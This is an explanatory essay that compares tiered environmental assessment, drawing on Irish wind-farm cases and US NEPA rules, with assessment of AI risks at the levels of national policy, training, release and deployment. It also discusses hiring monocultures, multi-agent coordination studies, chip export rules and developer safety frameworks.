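# Which Decisions AI Risk Assessments Should Attach To: National Policy, Training Runs, Model Releases and Single Deployments

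## How environmental assessment is divided between levels

An AI risk assessment studies the harms that an AI system, or a policy on AI, could cause, in order to inform a decision. AI involves a long chain of decisions. A government decides how much computing power to support and under what rules. A company trains a model, uses it internally and perhaps releases it. A hospital or an employer then decides whether to use it for some task. An assessment can change the decision it accompanies but has little effect on earlier ones, so it matters a good deal where in the chain it falls and which questions it leaves to other assessments.

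Environmental law has faced this problem for fifty years, and it divides assessment between levels, where a level is the kind of decision an assessment accompanies. Environmental impact assessment (EIA) is a study of the effects of one proposed project, such as a wind farm or a road, before an authority approves it. Strategic environmental assessment (SEA) is a study of the effects of a plan, programme or policy before a government adopts it and before anyone proposes the projects under it. *Guidance on Strategic Environmental Assessment*, a manual by Thérivel and González Del Campo for Ireland's Environmental Protection Agency, defines tiering as the organised transfer of information and issues from one planning level to another. Most of this transfer is from plan to project, though data from a project study can also inform the next plan.

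### Why governments added a second level

Assessment of projects came before assessment of plans and programmes. The US National Environmental Policy Act, in effect since 1970, covers federal "actions", which can include all three. *Tiering of Environmental Assessment*, by González Del Campo, Thérivel and Malepe, points out that agencies at first applied the Act mainly to projects. The European Union legislated for the assessment of projects in 1985 and of plans only in 2001.

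One problem with project studies is that they come late. By the time a developer applies to build a road, somebody has already decided that the region needs a road rather than a railway, and roughly where it should run. The study can lead the developer to move a junction or add a noise barrier, but it cannot easily reopen the choice of a road. Residents who object to any road must raise the point at a hearing about its details. González Del Campo and colleagues quote a complaint that companies and communities both go over the same questions in project after project.

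The other problem is cumulative effects, the harms that arise from many decisions together and that a study of any single decision would miss. In West Clare, on Ireland's Atlantic coast, the national planning appeals board approved a farm of only four turbines at Cahermurphy, which brought the number of planned or permitted turbines in the area to 128, according to the Irish Examiner's *Board finds Clare wind farm plan would not have significant impact*. The board refused a different scheme at Cahermurphy, for ten turbines, because together with other wind farms nearby it would have done unacceptable harm to birds, especially the hen harrier, according to the Irish Farmers Journal's *Planning refused for Clare wind farm due to hen harrier concerns*.

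A project assessment can catch a cumulative effect. In this case, it did so by rejecting one applicant because of what others had built or had permission to build. González Del Campo and colleagues see setting conditions in a plan as a matter of fairness as well as foresight, because the conditions bind every project equally and the last developer does not have to make up for all the earlier ones. This is the argument for SEA in principle, but whether it achieves these benefits in practice is disputed.

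### The ladder of questions

Thérivel and González Del Campo arrange the alternatives open to planners in a hierarchy. The top level is "why", meaning whether the plan is needed and what would happen without it. Next comes "what", such as how many homes or how much wind energy, and then "where". At the bottom are "how" and "when", such as the layout, access roads and timing of a particular wind farm. Strategic environmental assessment (SEA) covers the upper levels and environmental impact assessment (EIA) the lower ones, and whoever works at a lower level treats the answers from above as given.

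The middle level is awkward because the guidance lists "where" among the questions for both plans and projects. Both placements are reasonable, since a county can choose the areas fit for turbines and still leave the exact site to the developer. Other boundaries are less settled. Noise is normally a local issue and waste a regional one, but in practice Irish planners deal with both at every level. There is also a constant tension over how much a strategic study should cover, because covering everything obscures the main points and keeping to the main points leaves residents with questions about their own street.

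### The rules in Europe and the United States

The European Union's *Directive 2001/42/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001), usually known as the SEA Directive, requires authorities to assess plans in a list of sectors, from agriculture to land use, if those plans "set the framework for future development consent" of projects of the kinds that EU law on EIA covers (Article 3). For other plans that set such a framework, each member state determines whether significant effects are likely, using the criteria in Annex II. The first criterion is the degree to which the plan sets a framework for projects, by fixing their location, nature, size and operating conditions or "by allocating resources". This criterion concerns how much a plan constrains later decisions, so a modest zoning map may need an SEA even when a sweeping statement of national goals does not.

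In 2020, an Irish court held that the National Development Plan, which sits at the top of the Irish hierarchy, needed no strategic environmental assessment because it did not lay down criteria and detailed rules for developing land or for consents to particular projects. González Del Campo and colleagues note that, as a result, policies escape assessment while authorities must still assess the plans made under them. They cite a local planner who wondered why councils should bother when national and European policy-makers don't have to.

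Three provisions of the European Union's directive deal with repeated assessment. Where plans form a hierarchy, Article 4(3) requires member states to take into account that assessment will happen at several levels, "with a view to avoiding duplication". Article 5(2) limits each report to the information that can reasonably be expected, given current knowledge, the plan's level of detail, its stage in the process and the extent to which some questions are better assessed at another level. Article 5(3) allows those preparing a report to reuse information from other levels.

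Article 5(2) is the provision that lets planners leave matters to a later assessment, and it is open to abuse. A planner can properly leave turbine noise to the project study, when the height of the towers will be known, but the same wording could be used to put off anything inconvenient. Thérivel and González Del Campo try to prevent this by insisting that a promise to consider mitigation (measures to prevent or reduce a harm) at the project stage does not count as mitigation in an SEA.

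EU law also limits scoping out, which means leaving an issue out of a later assessment because an earlier one has settled it. According to the same guidance, planners cannot use an SEA to drop a whole environmental factor, such as biodiversity or air, from a later EIA, because the EIA Directive makes those factors compulsory. An SEA can support dropping a narrower issue, such as waste water, at a given site. Planners also cannot use an EIA to get round the duty to carry out an SEA, according to a ruling of the EU's Court of Justice, *Inter-Environnement Bruxelles*, cited by the law firm Philip Lee.

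The United States had fuller rules on tiering until 2025. The White House Council on Environmental Quality issued regulations under the National Environmental Policy Act in 1978, and González Del Campo and colleagues reproduce the tiering rule from the 2020 version. Agencies were to tier their studies where this would avoid repeated discussion, focus on "the actual issues ripe for decision" and exclude issues already decided or not yet ripe. After an agency had written a broad statement on a programme, its later statement on a site needed only to summarise the broad one, incorporate it by reference, and concentrate on issues specific to the site.

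For a high-speed railway, the first study might settle the broad corridor, and the second would take the need for the line as established and compare detailed routes between cities. For a national fund to renovate housing, the first study could set tests to apply to each house, such as whether it is on a floodplain, whether it is historic and whether the work affects a wetland. Only houses that raised a concern, or renovations unlike those in the first study, would then need further assessment. "Ripe" is arguably a more useful word than "strategic", because whether an issue is ripe depends on what someone can decide now, which avoids the argument over which issues are intrinsically large.

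The regulations rested on a 1977 executive order by President Carter. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and the Council on Environmental Quality withdrew the regulations, including the tiering rule, effective 11 April. The council's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) made the withdrawal final, on the ground that the council lacks authority to bind other agencies without the order.

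The remaining provision is a shorter one that Congress added to the Act in 2023. As published in govinfo's *The Public Health and Welfare*, the government's online text of title 42 of the US Code, it allows an agency to rely on a programme-level study in later studies of related actions if judicial review of the programme-level study was available. For five years the agency can do so without reviewing the analysis again, unless substantial new circumstances or information bear on it. After that, the agency must re-evaluate the analysis and its assumptions before relying on it. The provision contains nothing about ripeness and no instruction to tier.

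Each agency decides the rest. In *Implementation of the National Environmental Policy Act*, Scarlett (2025), the council's chairman, directed agencies to revise their procedures and offered a non-binding template. The Department of the Interior (2026) now keeps most of its procedures in a handbook outside the Code of Federal Regulations. Scarlett also cited a Supreme Court decision of May 2025, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, to remind agencies that the Act does not require them to analyse the effects of other projects separate in time or place. That leaves a programme-level study as the natural place to assess cumulative effects, but agencies currently have no government-wide regulation on how to divide the work between programme and project studies.

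### Clare and Glenmore

County Clare's wind energy strategy involves assessment at both levels. The county aimed at 550 megawatts of renewable energy by 2020, its share of a national target of 40%. Thérivel and González Del Campo list the seven alternatives in the SEA: changing the target or date, keeping the existing zoning, handling applications as they came, planning for biomass or tidal power instead, building wind farms only offshore, building them both offshore and onshore, and steering onshore farms towards good wind and existing infrastructure and away from sensitive areas. The strategy follows the last alternative. It sorts land by whether wind farms are acceptable there in principle, and it requires developers to map the environmental constraints on their sites and study the risk of landslides, particularly on peat.

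The Glenmore wind farm, near the village of Kilmihil, came up under this strategy. Clare Winds Limited applied to build up to 12 turbines. In its environmental study of 2014, which González Del Campo and colleagues quote, the company observed that the site already had permission for 11 turbines, that the council had on this basis deemed the area appropriate for wind farms in its strategy, and that the site's "strategic suitability" was therefore acceptable. It treated the broad "where" as closed. (They date the strategy to 2017–2023. Clare County Council's *Clare Wind Energy Strategy* refers to a previous edition for 2011–2017, and a study from 2014 presumably relied on that one.)

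Part of the influence ran upward, from project to plan, although the sequence looks like top-down tiering. An Bord Pleanála, the appeals board, described the new scheme as a replacement for the one already permitted, whose reference, 02/2228, suggests a 2002 application. So by the company's own account, an earlier project decision had helped to justify the zoning, and the zoning then helped to justify the next project on the same land.

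The zoning did not decide the application either. The council's own strategy had narrowed the study but did not bind the council, which refused permission on 30 July 2015. The company appealed, and the board (now Coimisiún Pleanála) granted permission with conditions on 24 October 2016, according to its *Case reference* (2016).

The company also made more use of the SEA's finding in favour of the site than of its mitigation measures. Its study for Glenmore filled some of the data gaps that the strategy had identified, on habitats, flood risk and water, but did not take up the mitigation measures. Of the three Clare wind farm studies that González Del Campo and colleagues examined, only Cahermurphy's did. Developers valued the SEA's findings. The Irish Times' *Major Clare wind farm gets approval* quotes Pádraig Howard, who ran another wind company in the west of the county, as calling it "critical"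 that the council had assessed the area and identified sites before anyone applied.

### Five levels of AI decision

AI raises the same questions about who decides, what alternatives they have and what they know. The table sets out five levels. Here, "release" means making a model available outside the company that developed it, and "single deployment" means one organisation's use of an AI system for a particular purpose.

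| Level | Who decides | Alternatives still open | Knowledge at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| National policy | Governments and legislatures | Whether to expand, steer or limit computing power; which rules to adopt; no intervention | Trends, forecasts and experience with existing models; nothing about most of the models to come |
| Training | The developer | Whether to train a model, how large, on what data, with what safeguards and when | The planned computation and data; tests of earlier and smaller models; the new model's abilities only as a forecast |
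| Internal use | The developer | Which staff and automated systems may use the model, for what work, with what access and monitoring | Early tests of the actual model; little experience of it in operation |
| Release | The developer, in some places with a regulator involved | No release, selected users, the general public, or downloadable weights; which safeguards | Fuller tests and experience from internal use; outside users' behaviour only as a forecast |
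| Single deployment | The organisation that will use the system | Whether to use AI for the task, which system, with what human checks | The purpose, the setting and the people affected; often little about how the developer built the model |

As in planning, the large choices come when knowledge of particular effects is thinnest. The likeness is loose in two respects, though.

The AI levels overlap in time. A developer may be training one model, using a second internally and selling a third while a legislature debates rules for all of them. Land-use planning doesn't always proceed in order either. Thérivel and González Del Campo warn that projects can emerge before plans and that long gaps between levels can leave the earlier study out of date. Even so, a wind farm generally needs consent before construction starts, and its effects stay largely around one site. By contrast, a company can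 use an AI model internally before anyone has finished assessing it for release, and after release the model can end up in thousands of deployments whose users had no part in the earlier assessments.

The second difference is that private firms make most of the decisions. The European Union's SEA Directive covers only plans that a public authority prepares or adopts and that laws or administrative rules require. A company's plan to train a series of ever larger models would fall outside that definition, whatever its consequences. Many government plans for AI would also be excluded, because the directive exempts budgets and plans that serve only national defence. The framework test also depends on somebody later granting or refusing consent to a project, which nobody does for most training runs.

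It is hard to predict whether private control will help or hinder tiering. González Del Campo and colleagues attribute part of the American success with tiering to one agency often writing both the broad study and the narrow one, and so keeping the savings. An AI developer likewise writes the studies at three of the five levels, so it has the same reason to reuse its work. But in Clare, the company that relied on the zoning had to put its study before a council and then an appeals board. A developer that carries findings from training to internal use may not have to satisfy anyone outside the company.

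## What makes a decision the right point for an assessment

González Del Campo and colleagues reviewed 53 journal articles and put timing first among the benefits of strategic assessment. There are at least five possible times to assess AI risks, so it helps to work out what would make one better than another.

### Four conditions

An assessment is worth doing if it leads somebody to choose differently. That requires an identifiable decision-maker with the power to act on the findings. A study of how AI is changing the job market, however good, doesn't inform a decision unless someone such as a minister or an employer is considering some measure.

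The decision-maker also needs alternatives. Once a company has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can copy them, so a recommendation against publishing them comes too late. The assessor needs to know enough to tell which alternatives are better. Before a developer has chosen a model's size and training data, an assessor can list harms that large models might cause, but has little basis for judging whether this one will cause them.

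Lastly, much of the harm must still lie ahead. A decision can meet this condition without meeting the one about alternatives, and vice versa. A company that has signed contracts to supply a model may have few alternatives left even though the model hasn't hurt anyone yet. Another company, whose staff have relied on a faulty model for six months, can still cancel its release but can't undo the errors the model has already caused there.

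Waiting generally improves knowledge, but it also closes off alternatives and gives harm time to happen.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this conflict in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) explains that to avoid a technology's harm, people must know that it has or will have harmful effects and be able to change it. Early in its life, they can change it but don't know enough to justify doing so. By the time they know, control has become "costly and slow", because other technologies depend on it and would have to change too. Collingridge's example was the car, whose design and use were easy to alter in 1908, when nobody could have foreseen the trouble with air pollution or leaded petrol.

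Collingridge thought better forecasting was a hopeless remedy. He recommended decisions that are easy to correct, where people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and reverse it at little expense. For AI, this advice would favour letting users access a model on the company's own servers, since the company can withdraw that access, over publishing the weights.

Croy objects that keeping a technology easy to correct costs money, because somebody must pay for monitoring and for keeping other options available. How much to spend depends on how likely and how serious the mistakes are, which Collingridge thought nobody could predict. In 1908, for example, nobody could have priced a system for monitoring exhaust fumes. Croy's own answer is that ignorance comes in degrees. The electric car of 1990 was also a new technology, but people could forecast its effects far better than those of the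 1908 car.

I think this objection succeeds-->

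## National AI and compute policy

Governments make some decisions about AI that developers and the organisations using their systems cannot. They write the export rules for advanced chips, which affect how much computing power developers in other countries can buy. They pay for public computing clusters and choose who may use them. They decide how quickly data centres get permits and power, and they influence how fast schools, hospitals and courts adopt AI through what they buy, subsidise and allow. A developer assessing one training run has to take these decisions as given, and so does an employer choosing a hiring tool.

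A government knows little about future models, but it can find out some things more easily than individual organisations can. An employer that buys software to screen job applicants may not know how many of its competitors have bought the same software, but a labour ministry can ask them all. Such information helps the government assess cumulative effects, which are the main argument for assessing AI risks nationally.

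### Three employers and one model

Suppose three employers each use AI to screen applicants, each wrongly rejects 10% of the qualified ones, and the same 1,000 qualified people apply to all three. If the errors are independent, all three employers will wrongly reject about one of those people (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%). If the employers use the same model and it makes the same errors each time, all three will wrongly reject the same 100 people, or 10%.

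| Wrongful rejections per person | People, with independent errors | People, with one shared model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 729 | 900 |
| One | 243 | 0 |
| Two | 27 | 0 |
| All three | 1 | 100 |

Each employer's own assessment shows 100 wrongful rejections among 1,000 qualified applicants in both columns. An employer would need to know whom the other two had rejected to notice the difference.

Most real cases fall between the columns. Suppose the three employers' tools share a component, so they give the same verdict on a fraction *c* of applicants and judge the rest independently. All three then reject a share 0.1*c* + 0.001(1 − *c*) of qualified applicants. At *c* = 0.2 this is about 2%, roughly twenty times the figure for independent errors, even though four in five applicants still get three separate judgements.

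This can happen even when employers buy different products. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) hypothesizes that outcomes become more alike whenever systems share components, such as training data or an underlying model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found a good deal of correlation between language models, even in their mistakes.

Wrongful rejections total 300 either way, and the shared model affects fewer people, so it isn't obvious that the shared model is worse. One reason to think it is worse is that harm isn't proportional to the count, because most applicants need only one job and a single rejection does them little harm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) sets out another argument, by the philosopher Kathleen Creel, which draws on contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's theory that an arrangement is wrong if the people under it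 could reasonably reject it. People whom every firm screens out could reasonably reject the arrangement if some feasible and cheap alternative would reduce such exclusion and not merely move it to others. Independent errors would reduce the number excluded here from 100 to 1, but it is unclear whether real employers could achieve independence cheaply.

### Evidence from real applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined how often applicants were rejected from every position they applied to. It used records from pymetrics, a vendor whose software scores applicants on how they play a set of online games. The records cover about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were not recommended for any. The study compared such rates with a baseline that kept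 each position's rejection rate the same but assumed the decisions about each person were independent. For every number of applications, rejection from all positions was more common than the baseline.

The researchers also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the vendor's models, and every applicant would have passed at least 52. But people don't apply everywhere, so the researchers limited each person to positions linked by shared applicants to the ones they had actually chosen. An applicant then needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with ten if the models' verdicts had been independent.

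This is weaker evidence than the worked example might suggest. Although 42 models served more than one company, very few applicants were screened by the same model at two employers, so most of the excess must come from models that were related but not identical. The study also counts rejections without establishing which were mistaken, and ten careful human recruiters would tend to agree about a weak applicant too.

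Bommasani and colleagues try to address this point with data from an earlier experiment, in which other researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms. Applicants were rejected everywhere they applied at almost exactly the rate expected if the firms had decided independently. However, the experimenters made the applicants about equally attractive, which removed the differences in quality that would make recruiters agree. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the excess at pymetrics came from the shared vendor.

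The same records also show a risk in replacing local assessments with a national one. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants. The ratio is about 0.90, well above the 0.8 threshold below which American regulators may investigate discrimination. But when the researchers examined each position separately, the ratio for Black applicants was significantly below 0.8 in 10.6% of them. Combining the figures hid these disparities, although examining positions only separately would miss applicants who are rejected everywhere.

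### Agents that share a resource

Experiments with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, can separate individual from collective behaviour more cleanly. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), researchers placed agents in groups of nine that could complete up to eight jobs, and gave every agent in a group the same record to read. They then added a number to each agent's instructions, using the same number for all nine agents in some groups and a different number for each agent in others. Over the whole experiment, the two arrangements used exactly the same set of instructions but distributed them differently among the groups.

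With a model called Sol, the agents' choices hardly differed in total: they requested one option, A, 160 times out of 216 with common numbers and 158 times with different ones. Yet groups with common numbers completed 5.12 jobs on average and groups with different numbers 7.25. An assessor who tested those agents one by one would have found nothing to report. (The effect depends on the model. Gemini behaved much like Sol, while Haiku chose A whatever number it received.)

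*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) reports a similar result in traffic. A shared warning sent the agents the same way, which made their total travel time high. Mixing people with agents lowered the total, but the agents, and so presumably whoever they were driving for, fared badly. In one mix with a high share of agents, people averaged 44 minutes and agents 80. The researchers advise evaluators to test populations of agents, because a choice that looks plausible for one agent can be inefficient for the group.

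*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that work for different people and compete for something those people share. Its 77 scenarios covered four simulated settings: researchers dividing a computing budget, programmers queuing to merge code before a deadline, patients seeking urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic, and groups arranging a meal or a trip. Each scenario compared a coordinator, a single agent that served everybody, with a team in which each person had a separate agent. Agents could message each other in some teams but not in others.

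Teams produced worse results than the coordinator in all four settings. With Claude Opus 5 and the shared computing budget, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value, a team with messages 30%, and a team without messages 7%. Teams did worse partly because agents stopped taking part as teams grew. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. In the meal and trip scenarios, one person had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The request was almost always sent to the agent that placed the order, but it reached that agent's working text before the order went through in only about half to two-thirds of cases.

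Communication between agents did not always improve results. In the clinic, teams without direct messages did as well as or better than teams with them for four of the five models, perhaps because all the agents could already read shared patient notes. Clearer instructions helped far more. When Opus 5 teams were told, among other things, not to put urgent patients off with alternatives and to finish the booking before ending the call, they booked 95.3% of urgent patients in time, compared with 84.3% for the coordinator, and rebooked the patients they displaced.

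The simulations in *Worse Together* have scarcity built in, and the harm comes from agents getting in each other's way, whereas the employers in the hiring example never interact. The paper therefore supports the general claim that assessing each part can miss a failure of the whole, but it is not evidence that sharing a model is dangerous. The remedies also differ, since the hiring example supports variety among decision-makers and the simulations support using one agent that knows what everybody needs.

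The remedies did not need a government either. Paliskara and colleagues recovered about 73% of the failed Opus 5 orders by having the platform block checkout until the agent had read its messages, and a booking company could do the same now. In hiring, pymetrics held the data on all 156 employers and could have run the comparison itself. Assessing cumulative effects requires an assessor who can see all the decisions involved, and sometimes that is a vendor or a platform. A government becomes necessary when the decisions span several vendors, when a vendor is unwilling to check, or when only a government can impose the remedy, such as a limit on how many public bodies rely on one supplier.

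### Cumulative effects in strategic environmental assessment

Environmental planners made this argument for SEA long ago, and the results have disappointed them. Gunn and Noble (2011) interviewed experts and practitioners from several countries for *Conceptual and methodological challenges to integrating SEA and cumulative effects assessment*. They found that working definitions of cumulative effects were typically weak, assessors added effects together in widely different ways, and links between strategic and project assessments were limited or absent. González Del Campo and colleagues quote a harsher passage from the paper, which describes SEA's capability as "inverse to the escalation of those problems" it is supposed to solve.

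The evidence is expert opinion from fifteen years ago. It still deserves some weight, because the people interviewed worked in the field and had little reason to disparage it.

AI assessors might do better than land-use planners at adding up effects in hiring, because the effect has a natural unit. An assessor with the data can count the people whom every employer rejected, whereas a planner has to combine lost habitat, noise and traffic. Many other worries about AI, such as dependence on a few suppliers or a gradual loss of skills, have no such unit, so Gunn and Noble's complaint about inconsistent ways of adding up effects would probably apply to them in full. A land-use plan also has a boundary on a map, so the assessor knows which projects to include, but national assessors of a model that people use in a hundred countries would have to decide for themselves what to include.

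### The chip rule of January 2026

A recent US decision shows that a government can make a major choice about computing power with little published assessment. On 15 January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the export-control agency in the US Department of Commerce, eased its policy on sales of Nvidia's H200 chip and similar or weaker products to China and Macau. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that license applications would be denied with case-by-case review for exporters that meet certain conditions.

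The exporter must show that the sales won't delay orders from American customers or divert factory capacity. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and the buyer must screen remote users. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of shipments to American customers.

The 50% limit addresses cumulative effects. An official reviewing a single application could not have derived it, and it binds all exporters collectively, much as conditions in a county plan bind all wind farms. The bureau has set up two levels, a general policy with a limit and then a review of each licence, but it published no strategic assessment with them.

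The bureau estimated that the rule would add about 100 licence applications a year and 28.3 hours of form-filling, but it published no estimate of how many chips would go to China, what developers there could train with them, or what harm might follow. It justified the rule chiefly by the need to keep America's technological lead and protect the country's supply of chips, and it described the "primary direct benefit" as better national security. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempted the bureau from giving notice and inviting public comment. Because no law required comment, the bureau also had no duty to study the effects on small businesses, and it prepared no such study.

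Officials may well have had a classified analysis, but nobody outside government could check it or learn which alternatives it compared. The decision may also have been made by then. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes the rule and a matching 25% tariff as carrying out President Trump's pledge to allow the sales in return for a quarter of the revenue. CNAS judged the chips a significant step up from what China can obtain at home. To affect the main decision, an assessment would have had to come before the pledge rather than be attached to the rule.

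Data-centre policy raises a different problem, because the law requires assessments of environmental effects rather than AI risk. President Trump's executive order of July 2025 on data-centre permitting directed agencies to make more use of categorical exclusions, which are classes of action that need no detailed environmental study. The order itself needed no study under the National Environmental Policy Act, because the Act binds federal agencies and not the President. When an agency does study a site, it looks at matters such as power, water and land, but not at how people use the models trained there.

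### Assessments with no decision attached

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the US federal agencies responsible for critical infrastructure, such as water, energy and banking, to assess the risks of AI in their sectors within 90 days and then every year. Nine agencies produced 17 assessments. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed all of them in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

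GAO checked whether each agency had documented its method, identified how the sector uses AI, identified the risks, evaluated how large they were, identified mitigation measures and matched these to the risks. No assessment fully covered all six. Every agency had listed uses of AI, but most had not fully identified the risks, including how likely they were. None had measured risk by combining the likelihood of an event with the harm it would do, and without that measure an agency can't rank its risks. No agency had fully matched mitigation measures to its risks either.

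The agencies blamed the 90-day deadline and other factors. GAO put much of the fault on the Department of Homeland Security, whose guidance had left out some of these steps. The department issued a better template in August 2024, agreed with GAO that the template still had gaps, and promised to fill them in time for the next round in January 2025.

President Trump revoked the order that January. The department later told GAO that work under a related memorandum on infrastructure security had paused for a wider review. In February 2026 GAO still listed its recommendation as open, and the department estimated that it would complete the work by 31 March 2027, more than three years after the first assessments.

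Time and guidance explain much of this, but the assignment was also loose because the agencies only had to report to the department, which is easier than justifying a choice between options. A ministry deciding whether water companies may let AI control chlorine dosing would have had to ask how likely a failure was and how many people it would affect.

The International AI Safety Report has better evidence but is also not tied to any decision. Governments commissioned it at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, and a panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published the first full edition in January 2025. The panel summarises research on what general-purpose AI can do, its risks and how to mitigate them, and deliberately makes no policy recommendations. This is practical because some thirty countries nominated advisers and would probably not have agreed on advice about,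 say, chip exports.

Judged by the four conditions in the previous section, the report supplies knowledge but does not identify a decision-maker or a set of alternatives. It resembles the shared baseline data that planners keep for a region. A finance ministry could use it when comparing plans for a public computing cluster, but would still have to do the comparison itself.

### How policies escape

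The SEA Directive does not oblige governments to fill the gap, as a long Irish case shows. In February 2018 the Irish government adopted the National Planning Framework, a land-use strategy up to 2040, together with the National Development Plan, a ten-year public investment programme worth up to €116 billion. It carried out an SEA of the framework but not of the investment plan. Friends of the Irish Environment, a campaign group, challenged both documents.

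The group lost in the High Court in *Friends of the Irish Environment Clg v The Government of Ireland* (2020), which held that the development plan did not need an SEA because it lacked detailed rules. The Court of Appeal upheld the result in 2021 but disagreed with some of the analysis. Before the Supreme Court, the government also argued that the framework had not needed an SEA, even though the government had done one. The Supreme Court referred questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

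In *Friends of the Irish Environment (Project Ireland 2040)* (2024), the European Court of Justice answered the question on a different ground, the directive's condition that laws or administrative rules must require the plan. In earlier cases the court had read this condition generously, accepting a specific legal basis for a plan even if nobody had to adopt one. But the Irish government had acted solely under the constitutional clause that gives it executive power, and a measure adopted that way falls outside the directive even if it sets the framework for later consents. The court therefore did not need to decide whether the investment plan was also exempt as a budget.

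On this reading, a policy's legal basis can matter more than its effects. A cabinet that adopts a national computing plan under its general executive power needs no SEA, but it probably needs one if it adopts the same plan under a statute that lays down who prepares it and how, and the plan guides consents for data centres. British regulations keep the directive's definition. The government's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, which aims to expand public AI computing at least twentyfold by 2030, therefore presumably needs no SEA either, since no statute called for the plan. Even if a plan met the definition, the SEA would cover only its environmental effects, not what the computing power is for.

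The judges ruled that because the framework is not a plan under the directive, it falls outside the hierarchy within which authorities may avoid repeating an assessment. A regional or county authority that must assess its own plan therefore cannot excuse environmental harm by saying that it results from the framework's guidelines. This seems a sensible rule for AI too. A government could still adopt a national strategy without assessing it, but nobody at a lower level could cite the strategy as having settled whether the risks were acceptable.

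### The case against national assessment

Sceptics argue, with good reason, that governments should not assess AI risk at the level of national policy because national strategies are vague. When a plan promises leadership in AI and more computing power, an assessor can say only that some benefits and some harms will probably follow, and that finding is too general for any later decision to contradict. The Irish High Court's ruling rests on a version of this point, since a plan without detailed rules gives an assessor little to examine. As one would expect from such an exercise, the 17 infrastructure assessments list uses but give no likelihoods.

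National decisions are also political. González Del Campo and colleagues cite planning research that found a planning level's real role depends on who has the power to define the situation, regardless of the level's formal rank. Ministers make promises to voters, companies and other governments, and officials then write the supporting documents. The H200 decision seems to have happened this way, and a compulsory study might only have produced a longer justification for the President's pledge.

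The objection about vagueness is convincing for strategies but much less so for rules. The chip rule sets limits on processing performance, memory bandwidth and shipments, so an assessor could have compared alternatives directly. With a shipment limit of 25% instead of 50%, buyers in China and Macau could receive at most a fifth of the combined supply instead of a third. Exporters must already give the bureau their American sales figures, so officials could convert those shares into numbers of chips and then into a range for the training runs those chips would support. Estimating the harm from those training runs is the uncertain step, but a range would still be more useful than an estimate of paperwork.

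The political objection is harder to answer, because no study would likely have stopped the President from keeping a promise he had already made. A study could still have affected the decisions the rule leaves open. Officials now review licences one at a time, and each shipment may look harmless beside the total. A published estimate of the combined effect would give them a common figure to judge against and give Congress a forecast to compare with what happens.

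## Developers' safety frameworks and training runs

Government policy affects how much computing power a developer can get, and the developer decides what to train with it. Several developers have published safety frameworks, which set rules for that decision and later ones. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a framework as guidelines on how and when a company will test its models for dangerous capabilities, and how the results will affect their development or deployment. The company specifies in advance which capabilities would be intolerable without enough safeguards, such as the ability to help people with basic technical training make and use a biological weapon.

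A safety framework is the closest AI equivalent to a plan under SEA. Much like County Clare's wind strategy for turbines, it sets the conditions under which the company will approve each model or hold it back, without approving any model itself.

Clare's planners also considered alternatives to onshore wind, whereas a framework of the kind the Forum describes seems to be based on the assumption that the company will keep training more capable models. It covers how and when to train them, but leaves the reasons for training them to the board.

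### Who assesses the framework

The most complete requirements for frameworks are in the EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign voluntarily as a way of complying with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, from the European Commission, applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the EU's legal class for the most capable models.

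A signatory's framework must define and justify risk tiers (bands of severity or capability) and outline the mitigation the company would need at each tier. It must also state who in the company is responsible for managing the risks, and whether governments or other outsiders influence the decision to proceed. The signatory notifies the Commission's AI Office of the framework and records every later change, with reasons, in a changelog. The signatory assesses the framework if there are grounds to doubt that it is still adequate.

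Planners usually assess their own plans too, but the SEA Directive requires them to consult environmental authorities and the public on the draft before adopting it. The Code's steps are to create, implement and update a framework and notify the AI Office, with no public consultation.

The United States leaves more to the company. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the American advocacy group ARI, argues that no law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. It says each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own commitments in the past two years, and no outside standard prevented this. ARI wants binding federal rules, so it has a reason to put this strongly. A change to a framework also isn't necessarily a retreat, since counties revise their strategies when they learn more. But a changelog only lets outsiders see that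 a company has moved a threshold, and somebody else would have to judge whether the move was justified.

### Regulating the developer instead of the model

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, proposes giving regulators that job by applying the law to the company as a whole. It suggests covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one, though the figure is illustrative. A covered company would be accountable for how it trains, tests, guards and deploys its models, as well as for the models' properties.

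Their best argument is that assessing a single model would miss some of a company's failures. A company might guard a valuable algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it and builds its own models. It might hire someone who sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the internal committee meant to prevent this.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a developer with two models. One is a highly capable autonomous agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology, and the other is much weaker but has that knowledge. Each might pass its own assessment even though the two together could do what neither can do alone, which is a cumulative effect inside one company.

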